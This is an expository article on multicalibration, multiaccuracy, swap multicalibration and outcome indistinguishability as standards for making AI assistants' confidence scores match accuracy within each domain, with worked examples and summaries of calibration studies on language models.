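# Multicalibration and related standards for AI confidence that holds in every domain

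## Why confidence that is right on average can be wrong in every domain

Multicalibration is a standard that requires probability estimates to match observed frequencies within each of many overlapping groups of cases, as well as over all cases together. Computer scientists developed it for risk scores about people, such as the chance that a borrower repays a loan. They have since applied it to AI assistants that attach a probability to each answer, because those probabilities can be right on average but too high in medicine and too low in geography.

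### Confidence, calibration and two measures of error

A *confidence score* (or predictor) is a function f that gives each question-and-answer pair x an estimated probability f(x) that the answer is correct. The estimate can come from the probabilities a language model assigns to its possible outputs, from asking the model to state a percentage, or from a separate program that grades answers. The *correctness label* y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If an assistant names Canberra as the capital of Australia with 90% confidence, then f(x) = 0.9 and y = 1.

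One answer cannot show whether 0.9 was a good number, but a large collection of answers can. A score has *calibration*, or plain calibration, when a fraction v of all the answers with score v are correct:

Pr(y = 1 | f(x) = v) = v, for every score value v that occurs.

Of 100 answers at 0.8, then, 80 should be right. Real scores miss by some amount, and the *expected calibration error* (ECE) measures how much. It takes the gap between score and accuracy at each score value and averages the gaps, with weights equal to how often each value occurs:

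ECE = Σ (n(v) / n) × |a(v) − v|

Here n is the number of answers, n(v) the number with score v, and a(v) the fraction of those that are right. Suppose 60 answers have a score of 0.9 and 48 of them are right, while 40 answers have a score of 0.5 and 24 of them are right. The ECE is 0.6 × |0.8 − 0.9| + 0.4 × |0.6 − 0.5| = 0.10. Without the absolute values, the two errors would partly cancel. Mean confidence is 74% and accuracy is 72%, so the difference between the two averages, which many studies report as the overconfidence gap, is only 2 points. Few answers share exactly the same score, so researchers sort scores into bins, often ten of equal width. ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) warn in *ConfidenceBench* that the result is sensitive to the choice of bins.

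The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence score and correctness label, and lower is better:

Brier score = (1 / n) × Σ (f(x) − y)²

At 0.8 confidence, a right answer contributes (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 to the Brier score and a wrong one contributes (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. The Brier score falls when a predictor separates right answers from wrong ones, but expected calibration error (ECE) does not measure this separation. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is easy to exploit, because a predictor that gives every answer the same confidence, equal to the overall accuracy, has an ECE of zero.

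### A thousand answers at 0.8

Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 questions, gives every answer a confidence of 0.8, and gets 800 right. Half the questions are about medicine and half about geography. Within each subject, half the questions have a numerical answer, such as a dose or a population.

| Questions | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, asking for a number | 250 | 150 | 60% | 80% |
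| Other medicine | 250 | 200 | 80% | 80% |
| Geography, asking for a number | 250 | 200 | 80% | 80% |
| Other geography | 250 | 250 | 100% | 80% |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 80% | 80% |

Overall, the score is perfectly calibrated. Every answer has a score of 80%, and 80% of the answers are right, so the ECE is 0. In medicine, though, 350 of 500 answers are right, which is 70%, so the confidence is 10 points too high. In geography, 450 of 500 are right, which is 90%, so the confidence is 10 points too low. The two errors cancel when the domains are combined.

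A *group* is a set of question-and-answer pairs that a yes-or-no rule picks out, such as "about medicine." Groups may overlap. The group "asks for a number" has 500 pairs, half about medicine and half about geography, and 350 of its answers are right.

Some predictors would get a better (lower) Brier score than the constant 0.8, which scores 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. A predictor that gave 0.7 to medicine and 0.9 to geography would score 0.15, and one that gave each of the four cells its own accuracy would score 0.14. But you can't tell from the 0.16 alone that the problem is in medicine.

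Averages like these would be harmless if every user asked questions from all domains, but *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models* (Li, Khandelwal and Guu, 2024) observes that a given user's questions more often come from a narrow slice, such as abstract algebra or virology. A clinic whose staff put all 500 medical questions to the assistant would expect 100 wrong answers and get 150. A geography teacher who double-checks any answer with a stated confidence below 85% would spend time checking answers that are right 90% of the time.

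This assistant lacks *meta-calibration*, a working term for the property that an assistant's confidence in its own answers matches its accuracy within each domain, not only overall. The term leaves open whether only the averages must match or whether confidence must match accuracy at every score value. The formal group standards differ on this point.

### Evidence from language models

Li and colleagues found a real example in LLaMA-65B, an open model that Meta released in 2023. They examined its calibration on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. The model looked well calibrated on the combined test, but most subjects individually had a higher ECE than the test as a whole. In a mixture of five subjects, the combined ECE was 0.02. Each of the five had a higher ECE on its own, and the ECE for virology was 250% higher than the combined figure. Overconfidence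 in some subjects had offset underconfidence in others.

Part of that difference must be noise, because a single subject has far fewer questions than the full test and chance gaps between confidence and accuracy add to ECE in either direction. On 100 questions, a perfectly calibrated score spread evenly over ten bins would show an ECE of about 0.1 by chance. But Li and colleagues found the same pattern in larger samples, on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, so noise is unlikely to explain all of the difference.

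Questions can also be grouped by language, which allows a cleaner comparison than subject does because translators can hold the content fixed. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models from eight families on human translations of MMLU questions in 15 languages. LLaMA3 had an ECE of 4.6% in English but averaged 23.1% in the other languages, where it was underconfident, so an audit in English alone would have missed the problem. Aya, a model built for multilingual use, was overconfident everywhere, with an ECE of 20.7% in English and 26.8% elsewhere. Seven of the eight families were worse calibrated outside English, and the eighth, Olmo3, was about as badly calibrated in English as elsewhere. Among the seven, the gap was smallest for Qwen3, whose developers had trained it on text in 119 languages. This suggests that the gap depends partly on language coverage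 in training.

A model can be fairly well calibrated and still get most answers wrong. In Yoruba, LLaMA3 had a fairly low ECE of 8.2%, yet it answered only 27.4% of the questions correctly, barely above guessing among four options. Its ECE was low because its confidence was low too.

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, gave six question sets to eleven models, including GPT-o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had each model state its confidence. They preregistered the study, committing to their analyses before they saw the data. Overall, mean confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%, but hardly any of the individual tasks had a gap close to those 9 points. Models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the US law school admission test and on a set where they judged whether someone else's answer was a fabrication. All but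 the smallest model were consistently underconfident on science trivia and on reading comprehension from the SAT, the US college entrance exam.

Michael and colleagues attribute the pattern to difficulty. As questions get harder, confidence falls less than accuracy does, so models are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. To test this on a single topic, they wrote a set of questions about age at death. The model gets a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US actuarial tables supply the true probability. Models stated an average of 34.2% for the one-year margin, where the true figure was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the twenty-year margin, where it was 92.0%.

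If that account is right, overall calibration depends partly on the mix of questions in the test. Adding science trivia could then improve the overall score for those eleven models. In the running example, the same assistant would look 6 points overconfident overall if medicine made up 80% of the questions instead of half.

Better models' confidence may track difficulty more closely. On the age-at-death questions, the reasoning models (those that work through intermediate steps before they answer) had an average ECE of 0.037, against 0.150 for the others. But confidence can still change too little with difficulty, even after training meant to fix this. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with a reward for accurate confidence, then compared its results on an easier and a harder mathematics test. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder test, but mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

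### The newest models

Studies of late-2026 models often cover only one domain, and their results are similarly uneven. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 was the best calibrated of eight models on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, but its confidence exceeded its accuracy by 10.1 points on MMMU-Pro, where questions come with images. *Jev in Medicine* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol was overconfident on every medical benchmark in the study, by 8.4 to 16.0 points. At a medium reasoning setting, its answers given with confidence between 0.8 and 0.9 were right only 41.1% of the time.

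The error can also go in either direction. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) reports that, when asked to name the author of a text, Claude Fable 5.2 was underconfident, with a mean confidence of 17.5% and an accuracy of 27.0%, while Gemini 4 Carbon was overconfident, with a mean confidence of 23.0% and an accuracy of 16.7%. These results come from different models on different tasks, so together they do not describe any one assistant.

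The best recent comparison of several tasks on the same models is *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026). The study had models judge whether a response contained one of five kinds of error, such as a false fact or a claim that contradicts the source text, and compared each model's confidence in its verdicts with its accuracy. GPT-6 Luna was overconfident by 18 points on average and by 31 points when it checked responses against a source text. Across the five cheaper judges, including Luna, the dataset accounted for 58% of the variation in overconfidence and the model for 15%, so knowing the dataset helped more than knowing the model in deciding how far to trust a stated confidence of 90%. Each kind of error came from only one or two datasets, so the study cannot separate the effect of the kind of error from the effect of how the dataset was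 built.

A model's confidence errors sometimes run in the same direction in every domain, so they don't cancel in the average. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found Claude Opus 4.6 underconfident on all four of their question types, from spatial puzzles to questions nobody could answer without having been there. Raising its confidence by a single amount would have moved its average in the right direction on every type. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial puzzles and on recalling exact words from books, but slightly underconfident on the unknowable questions, so no single shift would have helped on every type.

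Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, examined how common the second situation is across 48 combinations of open model and benchmark. Their method searches for regions of over- and underconfidence without using subject labels. In 18 of the 48, calibration error in the worst region exceeded the overall figure by at least 0.06, and that region held 41% of the test questions on average. In several model families, calibration was more uneven in larger models. All twelve models were base models, which lack the later training that turns a model into an assistant, so the results are limited evidence about products.

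Some audits by domain measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which is different from calibration. Separation is the chance that a random right answer carries more confidence than a random wrong one, so a coin toss would score 0.5. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) measured it for 33 models in six areas of MMLU. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.712 overall, 0.889 on applied and professional subjects and 0.485 on natural science. Cacioli cautions that such profiles of single models are mostly unreliable. A firmer result is that, across the 33 models, confidence separates best on applied subjects. A model can have either property without the other. If it is right 80% of the time and always reports 0.8 confidence, it is calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can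 Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra was highly overconfident about its chances on 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, yet it tended to give higher probabilities to the conjectures it went on to resolve.

### Domains inside domains

Suppose the maker of the assistant in the running example lowers the assistant's confidence to 0.7 in medicine and raises it to 0.9 in geography, so that confidence matches accuracy in each domain. The assistant is still right on only 60% of medical questions that ask for a number and on 80% of other medical questions, so its overconfidence on the first group and underconfidence on the second cancel out within medicine, as the errors in the two domains did before.

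Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) report a real example in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*. They had already corrected a confidence score for Qwen3-8B topic by topic, and for computer-security answers with scores between 0.7 and 0.8, mean confidence (76.1%) was close to accuracy (74.7%). They then split these answers by the model's written reasoning. Accuracy was 50.0% when the reasoning compared several plausible answers and 90.6% otherwise, but mean confidence was about 76% in both groups. The split rests on fewer than a hundred answers, so the exact percentages are rough, but a 40-point difference is hard to attribute to chance.

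Researchers studying fair risk scores met this problem first. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) introduced multicalibration with the example of a lender and a financially disadvantaged community. The lender gives every member of the community the same low probability of repayment, equal to the community's average. The score is perfectly calibrated over the community, but members who would have repaid are still denied loans. The researchers argued that calibration for a few large groups gives too little protection, while accuracy for every conceivable group would require near-perfect predictions, which no small sample of data can support. Multicalibration therefore requires calibration for every sufficiently large group that a chosen class of simple rules can identify, including groups that overlap.

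Multicalibration was first defined for groups of people, but the same definitions apply to an assistant's groups of questions and answers. The reasons for choosing a group are different, though. A community of borrowers has its own claim to fair treatment, whereas "medical questions that ask for a number" matters as a group only because someone will act on the answers.

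## Choosing between multiaccuracy, calibrated multiaccuracy and multicalibration

The simplest way to make confidence right in every domain is to sort the question-and-answer pairs into separate groups and calibrate each group on its own. Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues (2024), in *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores*, turned this idea into a standard for language models. A rule b assigns each pair x to exactly one of a finite number of groups, and the score f has *QA-calibration* when

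The score f is calibrated within every group if Pr(y = 1 | f(x) = v, b(x) = s) = v for every group s and every score value v that occurs in that group.

The groups can be a list of subjects, but Manggala and colleagues build them automatically. DistilBERT, a small language model, turns each pair into a vector of 768 numbers, so that pairs with similar content tend to lie close together. An algorithm then repeatedly splits the space of vectors along one dimension at a time. With no splits there is one group, and QA-calibration is the same as plain calibration. Each further level of splits makes the groups finer and leaves less data in each. Groups built this way have no names, so a hospital could not easily tell which ones contain its questions. The standard's error measure also averages over all pairs, so a large error in a small group barely changes it.

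### Why overlap matters

Confidence scores are easy to correct when groups don't overlap, because changing the scores in geography doesn't affect those in medicine. If groups overlap, correcting the scores in one can miscalibrate another. In the example from the previous section, the assistant is right on 70% of medical questions, 90% of geography questions and 70% of questions that ask for a number. Suppose its developer calibrates both subjects by setting confidence to 0.7 in medicine and 0.9 in geography. Half the questions that ask for a number are medical and half are geographical, so their mean confidence is 0.8, which is 10 points too high. Lowering those scores by 0.1 fixes the numerical questions, but it reduces mean confidence to 0.65 in medicine and 0.85 in geography, both 5 points too low.

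One pass through the groups is not enough, but repeated passes would shrink the errors step by step, and general correction algorithms work on a similar principle. The developer could instead treat every combination of groups as a separate cell. That is practical for two subjects and one extra property, which make four cells. But twenty yes-or-no properties make more than a million cells, most of which would have no labelled answers. Multiaccuracy and multicalibration avoid this problem by setting requirements for each group rather than each combination.

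### The definitions

Let G be the chosen collection of groups, and for each group g let g(x) = 1 if the pair x belongs to it and 0 if not. *Multiaccuracy* requires the average score to match the accuracy in every group. With a tolerance of ε, the requirement is

|E[g(x) × (y − f(x))]| ≤ ε, for every group g in G,

where E is the average over all answers. Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, give the example of groups that combine up to four attributes, such as race, gender and two others, so that one person belongs to many groups at once.

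Because the average runs over all answers, a group's error counts in proportion to the group's size. A tolerance of 0.01 would rule out a 10-point gap in a group with half the answers, which contributes 0.05, but allow a 50-point gap in a group with 1% of them, which contributes only 0.005. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead measure the gap within each group and require every group to have some minimum size. A standard that sets a tolerance has to specify which of these measures it uses, because the same ε can be strict under one and require almost nothing under the other.

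Multiaccuracy alone permits badly miscalibrated scores. Suppose half of an assistant's medical answers are right and nothing distinguishes them from the wrong ones. A score that gives 1 to a random half of the answers and 0 to the rest has the correct average, but half the answers given 1 are wrong.

*Calibrated multiaccuracy* adds plain calibration over all answers. This excludes the random score, because answers scored 1 must all be right, and extra right answers in one subject can't make up for wrong ones in another. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) introduced the combination. *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (Lu, Noarov and Roth, 2026) defines the combined error as the larger of the ECE and the worst group's multiaccuracy error.

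*Multicalibration* requires calibration at every score value inside every group:

Σ Pr(f(x) = v) × |E[g(x) × (y − v) | f(x) = v]| ≤ ε, for every group g in G,

where the sum runs over the score values v. The left side equals the group's own ECE multiplied by the group's share of all answers. If the absolute value were taken after the sum and not before it, a positive error at one score value could cancel a negative error at another, and the formula would reduce to multiaccuracy. If the collection includes the group of all answers, multicalibration also implies plain calibration. A multicalibrated score therefore has calibrated multiaccuracy, and a score with calibrated multiaccuracy is multiaccurate, but neither implication runs the other way.

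Definitions of multicalibration also differ in how they treat rare cases. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues exempt a fraction ε of each group, because some scores have too few members to check. They also measure the error at each score relative to the number of members who have it, so that a developer can't pass by spreading the answers over thousands of scores, each too rare to count. Fedorova and colleagues square the errors and let the tolerance grow as the group shrinks.

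### An example that separates the standards

Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, split equally among four cells. (This is a new assistant, not the one in the running example.)

| Cell | Answers | Confidence | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, high score | 250 | 0.8 | 175 | 0.7 |
| Medicine, low score | 250 | 0.6 | 175 | 0.7 |
| Geography, high score | 250 | 0.8 | 225 | 0.9 |
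| Geography, low score | 250 | 0.6 | 125 | 0.5 |

The score is calibrated overall, since 400 of the 500 answers at 0.8 are right, as are 300 of the 500 at 0.6. It is also multiaccurate, because mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.7 in each subject. It therefore satisfies calibrated multiaccuracy with no error, but it fails multicalibration by 0.1 at each confidence level in each subject. In medicine, answers at 0.8 are no more reliable than answers at 0.6, so the score is useless for telling which answers to trust more. In geography, the difference in accuracy between the two levels is larger than the 0.2 difference in confidence.

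The failure can leave users worse off. Suppose checking an answer means a loss of 1 unit and an undetected error means a loss of 4, so checking is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 25%. A clinic that follows the score leaves the 0.8 answers unchecked and checks the rest. It loses 300 units from 75 undetected errors and 250 from 250 checks, a total of 550, compared with 500 if it had ignored the score and checked all 500 answers. The geography users who follow the score lose 350 units (from 25 undetected errors and 250 checks), compared with 500 if they had checked everything. Across both subjects the score saves 100 units, so a provider that looks only at the total would see a benefit and miss the clinic's extra loss of 50.

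A multicalibrated version gives 0.7 to all the medical answers, 0.9 to the better geography answers and 0.5 to the other geography answers. The clinic then checks everything and pays 500, and the geography users still pay 350.

### Swap multicalibration

Multicalibration limits each group's error only on average over the score values, so when there are many groups, every value can be wrong for some group even if each group's average error is small. Suppose a score uses ten values equally often, and each of ten groups has an error of 0.1 at one value, different for each group, and no error elsewhere. Each group's average error is then only 0.01, but every value is off by 0.1 for one group.

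Gopalan, Kim and Reingold (2023), in *Swap Agnostic Learning, or Characterizing Omniprediction via Multicalibration*, closed this gap with *swap multicalibration*, which picks out the worst group separately at each score value before averaging:

Σ Pr(f(x) = v) × max over g in G of |E[g(x) × (y − v) | f(x) = v]| ≤ ε.

In the example this error is 0.1, ten times the standard figure. The benefit is a guarantee that covers all groups together. With a swap tolerance of 0.01, at most 10% of answers can have a score value at which at least one group is off by 0.1 or more. Ordinary multicalibration applies the same 10% limit to each group separately, so the score values with errors that large can differ between groups and together cover the whole scale.

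Gopalan and colleagues regard multicalibration and swap multicalibration as essentially equivalent, for two reasons. The known algorithms for multicalibration already produce swap multicalibrated scores, and rounding any multicalibrated score to a grid of width δ makes it swap multicalibrated, with a tolerance of at most 2√(ε/δ) + δ instead of ε. But with a grid width of 0.1, a tolerance of 0.001 becomes a guarantee of only 0.3, so an auditor who needs the swap version should measure it directly.

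### What plain calibration adds to multiaccuracy

The random score above was multiaccurate only because nothing could distinguish right answers from wrong ones. But multiaccuracy doesn't guarantee a useful score even when the groups themselves carry information, as Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026) proved in *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy*. Their counterexample uses three random bits and translates easily to an assistant.

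Suppose a question can have three properties: its topic is common, it is in English, and the model gives the same answer when asked twice. Each property holds for half the questions, independently of the others, and an answer is right when at least two of them hold. Now take a score that uses the same rule but reverses the third property. It is 1 when at least two of "common topic", "English" and "different answers when asked twice" hold, and 0 otherwise.

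| Common topic, English | Same answer twice | Share | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Yes or no | 25% | Right | 1 |
| Only one | Yes | 25% | Right | 0 |
| Only one | No | 25% | Wrong | 1 |
| Neither | Yes or no | 25% | Wrong | 0 |

If the groups depend only on topic and language, the score is perfectly multiaccurate. For example, where one of the two properties holds, half the answers are right and the average score is 0.5. But half the answers scored 1 are right, and so are half the answers scored 0, so the score doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and relabelling its two values wouldn't change that. By contrast, someone who trusted answers on common topics and distrusted the others would be correct 75% of the time.

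The same kind of failure exists beyond the three-bit example, for practically any collection of groups, under a standard assumption from cryptography that some easily computed functions are indistinguishable from coin flips by any rule in the class. Multiaccuracy alone guarantees something only when a group rule is correct more than 75% of the time. For example, if a rule is correct 90% of the time, a person who guesses "right" with a probability equal to the score will be correct at least 80% of the time.

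Kim and colleagues had earlier found a similar guarantee for single groups. If you call an answer right whenever its score is above 0.5, your error rate within a group is at most 2(ε + τ)/γ, where γ is the group's share of all answers and τ measures how far the best rule in the class is from perfectly separating right and wrong answers in that group. If a group has a fifth of the answers and ε and τ are both 0.01, the bound is 20%. The bound quickly becomes useless as the group shrinks or the best rule gets worse.

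Plain calibration changes the picture. Casacuberta and colleagues show that if a score has calibrated multiaccuracy with tolerance ε, then calling an answer right whenever its score is above 0.5 is at least as accurate as the best group rule, minus 2ε. The proof has two steps, and each uses one half of the standard:

- A calibrated score can be useless only if it stays close to 0.5, because an answer scored 0.9 really is right 90% of the time.
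- A multiaccurate score cannot stay close to 0.5 if some group rule predicts correctness, because its averages have to follow the accuracy of that group.

To calibrate the backward score in the example, a developer would have to replace both of its values with 0.5. The average score on common topics would then be 0.5, but accuracy there is 75%, so the new score would no longer be multiaccurate.

The guarantee is weaker than it sounds for an assistant because it concerns a cut-off at 0.5, and good assistants are right more than half the time in most groups. The best rule for a group is then often to trust everything, and a score can match that rule without any skill. In the four-cell example, every score is above 0.5, so the guarantee holds but does not help the clinic.

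### What multicalibration adds

The clinic's cut-off was 0.75, but a user who weighs errors differently would choose a different one. *Omniprediction* means that a single score serves many such users without retraining. Each user has a loss function, which assigns a loss to every action under every outcome, and picks the action that would be best if the score were the true probability. The score is an omnipredictor if, for every loss function in some family, the resulting average loss exceeds that of the best rule in a benchmark class by at most a small tolerance.

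Multicalibration is enough for omniprediction across all well-behaved convex losses. A convex loss, such as squared error, rises at a constant or increasing rate as the action moves away from the best one. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* showed that calibrated multiaccuracy is enough for a narrower family of losses, those used to fit generalized linear models such as logistic regression. Because it is also easier to reach than multicalibration, Casacuberta and colleagues call it "the Goldilocks zone" between multiaccuracy and multicalibration.

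Only multicalibration provides protection when the stakes depend on the score. A clinic might use answers scored 0.9 to set doses and answers scored 0.6 only as leads to look up, so an error would do far more harm at 0.9 than at 0.6. Gopalan and colleagues define *swap omniprediction*, where both the loss function and the competing rule can differ at each score value, and prove that for convex losses it is equivalent to swap multicalibration, apart from a limited change in the tolerance. This is the best theoretical argument for the stronger standard, because a developer who wants that guarantee can't get it from anything weaker.

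### A score can pass and carry no information

None of these standards guarantees that a score is informative. Suppose the developer in the four-cell example assigns 0.7 to every answer. Accuracy is 70% in medicine and 70% in geography, so this constant score is perfectly multicalibrated, and swap multicalibrated, for those two groups. But it gives users no reason to check one answer rather than another. The lender in the previous section, who gives everyone in a community the community's average, meets the standards in the same way.

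Comparing Brier scores makes the objection sharper:

| Score | Multicalibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 for every answer | Yes | 0.21 |
| Original: 0.8 and 0.6 in both subjects | No | 0.20 |
| Corrected: 0.7 in medicine, 0.9 and 0.5 in geography | Yes | 0.19 |

A regulator who required only multicalibration would accept the constant score and reject the original, although the original is much better for geography users.

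Usefulness doesn't imply calibration either. In *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction*, Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026) proved that an omnipredictor's mean confidence need not even match its overall accuracy. Suppose half the answers are right, in a pattern too complicated for any rule in the benchmark class to capture. A constant score of 0.5 is then about as good as any of those rules. Raising the score to 1 on exactly the right answers, and leaving it at 0.5 on the wrong ones, makes no user worse off, because scores only move towards the truth. But mean confidence is then 75%, while accuracy is 50%.

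The usual reply is that calibration and informativeness are separate properties, and that a standard should ask for both. The Brier score supplies the missing half, because for a perfectly calibrated score it has a simple form:

Brier score = a × (1 − a) − Var(f),

where a is the overall accuracy and Var(f) is the variance of the score. With a = 0.7 the first term is 0.21. The constant score has no variance, so it stays at 0.21, while the corrected score has a variance of 0.02. Among calibrated scores, then, the one with the lowest Brier score is the one that spreads its values most, and calibration ensures that the spread reflects real differences in accuracy.

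Finer groups help as well. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe a population in which half the members are certain to have the outcome and half are certain not to. A score of 0.5 for everyone is calibrated on the whole population, but once the first half counts as a group, the score has to be 1 for that half and 0 for the rest. Fedorova and colleagues note that if every pair had its own group, multicalibration would force the score to equal the true probability for each pair, which gives the lowest possible Brier score. No calibration set could support that many groups. They also warn that extra groups lower the Brier score only if they reveal errors that the existing groups miss. In their tests on Qwen3-8B, groups based on the model's written reasoning did so, and reduced the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% compared with topic groups alone.

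The correction is also unlikely to ruin a score that was already informative. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that any score has a multicalibrated version whose mean squared distance from the true probabilities is larger by less than 6ε, and that a correction which changes the scores a lot must bring them closer to the truth. But at a tolerance of 0.01, the bound allows an increase of up to 0.06, which is three times the difference between the best and worst scores in the table. Developers therefore still need to measure the Brier score before and after a correction.

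### A rule for choosing

The right standard depends on how people use the scores, especially whether they add them up or act on them one at a time.

Multiaccuracy is enough for decisions about totals within a group. A clinic manager who wants to know how many wrong answers to expect from 500 medical questions only needs the assistant's mean confidence in medicine to match its accuracy there. The same is true for an insurer that prices the assistant's errors by subject, or a company that decides whether to offer the assistant in medicine. The four-cell score would work well for all three.

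Calibrated multiaccuracy suits an organisation that applies one cut-off to all its questions and bears all the costs itself. A provider that sends every answer below 0.75 to human reviewers can predict how many errors the unreviewed answers will contain. In the four-cell example, it would expect 100 errors among the 500 unreviewed answers, and there would be 100. Calibrated multiaccuracy also needs fewer labelled answers than multicalibration, as Lu and colleagues have shown. But 75 of those 100 errors would be in medicine, so this standard is a poor choice if some users see only medical answers.

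Multicalibration is necessary when people act on individual scores within a group, for example by trusting an answer above some cut-off, checking it, or choosing between two answers. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) illustrates how much can go wrong with such uses while group averages look fine. Outside English, the tested models' accuracy was 3.5 points lower on average and their confidence 1.8 points lower, so the gap between the two shifted by under 2 points, which many audits of averages would accept. For each model, the study set the lowest cut-off that gave 95% accuracy in English, and 85% of the English answers passed it. Reaching 95% in the other languages required a new cut-off for each language, and only 73% of answers passed, or 60% in Tamil. Part of that drop occurred because confidence separated right from wrong answers less well outside English, which recalibration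 can't fix.

An organisation with a single fixed cut-off can ask for somewhat less than full multicalibration. It only needs mean confidence to match accuracy within every group, both among the answers above the cut-off and among those below it. This amounts to multiaccuracy with each group split in two. It is no longer enough once users choose their own cut-offs. If an assistant displays a percentage next to each answer, its developer can't know whether a given reader will rely on 70% or insist on 95%, so the assistant needs multicalibration. It also needs a limit on the Brier score, so that an assistant that gives every answer the same confidence can't pass. If the developer also wants to promise that a displayed 90% means the same thing in every group, it should use the swap version of multicalibration.

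## Stating the standard as a test that real outcomes must pass

Multiaccuracy and multicalibration compare confidence with accuracy group by group, but the same requirements can be stated as a test. The test replaces each correctness label with the toss of a weighted coin, so that an answer with a confidence of 0.8 has an 80% chance of being labeled "right", and checks whether anyone can tell the invented labels from the real ones. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) made this test a formal standard. The idea comes from cryptography, where a computed string of digits counts as random if no feasible test can distinguish it from coin flips.

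A *test* is a rule A that looks at a question-and-answer pair x and a label, then accepts or rejects. Sometimes the label is the real one, y, and sometimes it is a simulated one, ỹ, which equals 1 with probability f(x). The score f has *outcome indistinguishability* for a family of tests, with tolerance ε, if

|Pr(A accepts x with y) − Pr(A accepts x with ỹ)| ≤ ε, for every test A in the family.

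The left side is the test's *advantage*. Only the difference between the two acceptance rates counts against the score. Acceptance does not mean approval, and a high acceptance rate is neither good nor bad.

The assistant in the running example gives all 1,000 answers a confidence of 0.8 and gets 800 right. The test "labelled right" accepts 80% of cases whether the labels are real or simulated, so it has no advantage. The test "about medicine and labelled right" accepts 350 cases with real labels and, on average, 400 with simulated ones, an advantage of 0.05. A better test accepts medical answers labelled wrong and geography answers labelled right. It accepts 600 cases with real labels and about 500 with simulated ones, an advantage of 0.10.

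Each of these tests uses one case at a time, but an auditor usually has many. For tests that can query the score, Dwork and colleagues proved that the advantage on m cases is at most m times the largest advantage on a single case. With a tolerance of 0.001 per case, an auditor with 100 labelled answers could therefore still have an advantage of up to 0.1.

### Four levels of access

Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board auditing a program that predicts five-year survival. They distinguish four levels of audit by how much of the program the board can see. The same levels apply to auditing an assistant's confidence.

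| Level | What the tester sees besides the pair and its label | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| No access | Nothing | Accept if the answer is medical and labelled right |
| Sample access | The score of that pair | Accept if it is medical, scored 0.8 and labelled right |
| Oracle access | The score of any pair the tester asks about | Accept if it is labelled right and its score drops when the question is reworded |
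| Code access | The program that computes the score | Accept if it is labelled right and the program handles it by a special rule |

A tester at each level can run every test available at the levels above it in the table. Oracle access adds power only when the tester chooses queries after seeing the case. If a tester had to make all its queries before seeing the case and keep only a short summary of the answers, a larger family of sample-access tests, one for each possible summary, would do just as well.

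### Why the first two levels match multiaccuracy and multicalibration

Start with no access and the test "x is in group g and the label is 1". With real labels it accepts at the rate E[g(x) × y]. A simulated label is 1 with probability f(x), so with simulated labels the rate is E[g(x) × f(x)]. The advantage is therefore

|E[g(x) × (y − f(x))]|,

which is the multiaccuracy error of group g. A score passes all tests of this form exactly when it is multiaccurate with the same tolerance.

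The converse also holds. Any test whose only inputs are a pair and its label gains no advantage from pairs on which its output doesn't depend on the label. Let R be the pairs on which the test accepts only the label "right", and W those on which it accepts only "wrong". Its advantage is at most the multiaccuracy error of R plus that of W. In the running example, the best test had R = geography and W = medicine, each with an error of 0.05, and its advantage was their sum. So a score that is multiaccurate on R and W with tolerance ε/2 passes the test with tolerance ε.

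With sample access, the test can be "x is in group g, has score v, and is labelled right". The same subtraction gives

Pr(f(x) = v) × |E[g(x) × (y − v) | f(x) = v]|,

which is the contribution of score value v to the group's multicalibration error. One test can also capture the whole error. Within the group, it accepts right answers at score values where confidence is too low and wrong answers where confidence is too high. All the gaps then count in the same direction, and the advantage equals the sum over score values. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, use this argument to express plain ECE as the largest advantage of any test that sees only the score and the label.

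The four-cell example from the previous section shows what a tester gains by seeing the scores. The assistant gave half its medical answers 0.8 and half 0.6, but 70% were right at both levels. A tester who can't see the scores finds 350 right medical answers among the real labels and expects 350 among the simulated ones. A tester who can see them can accept medical answers labelled wrong at 0.8 or right at 0.6. This test accepts 250 real cases and an expected 200 simulated ones, an advantage of 0.05.

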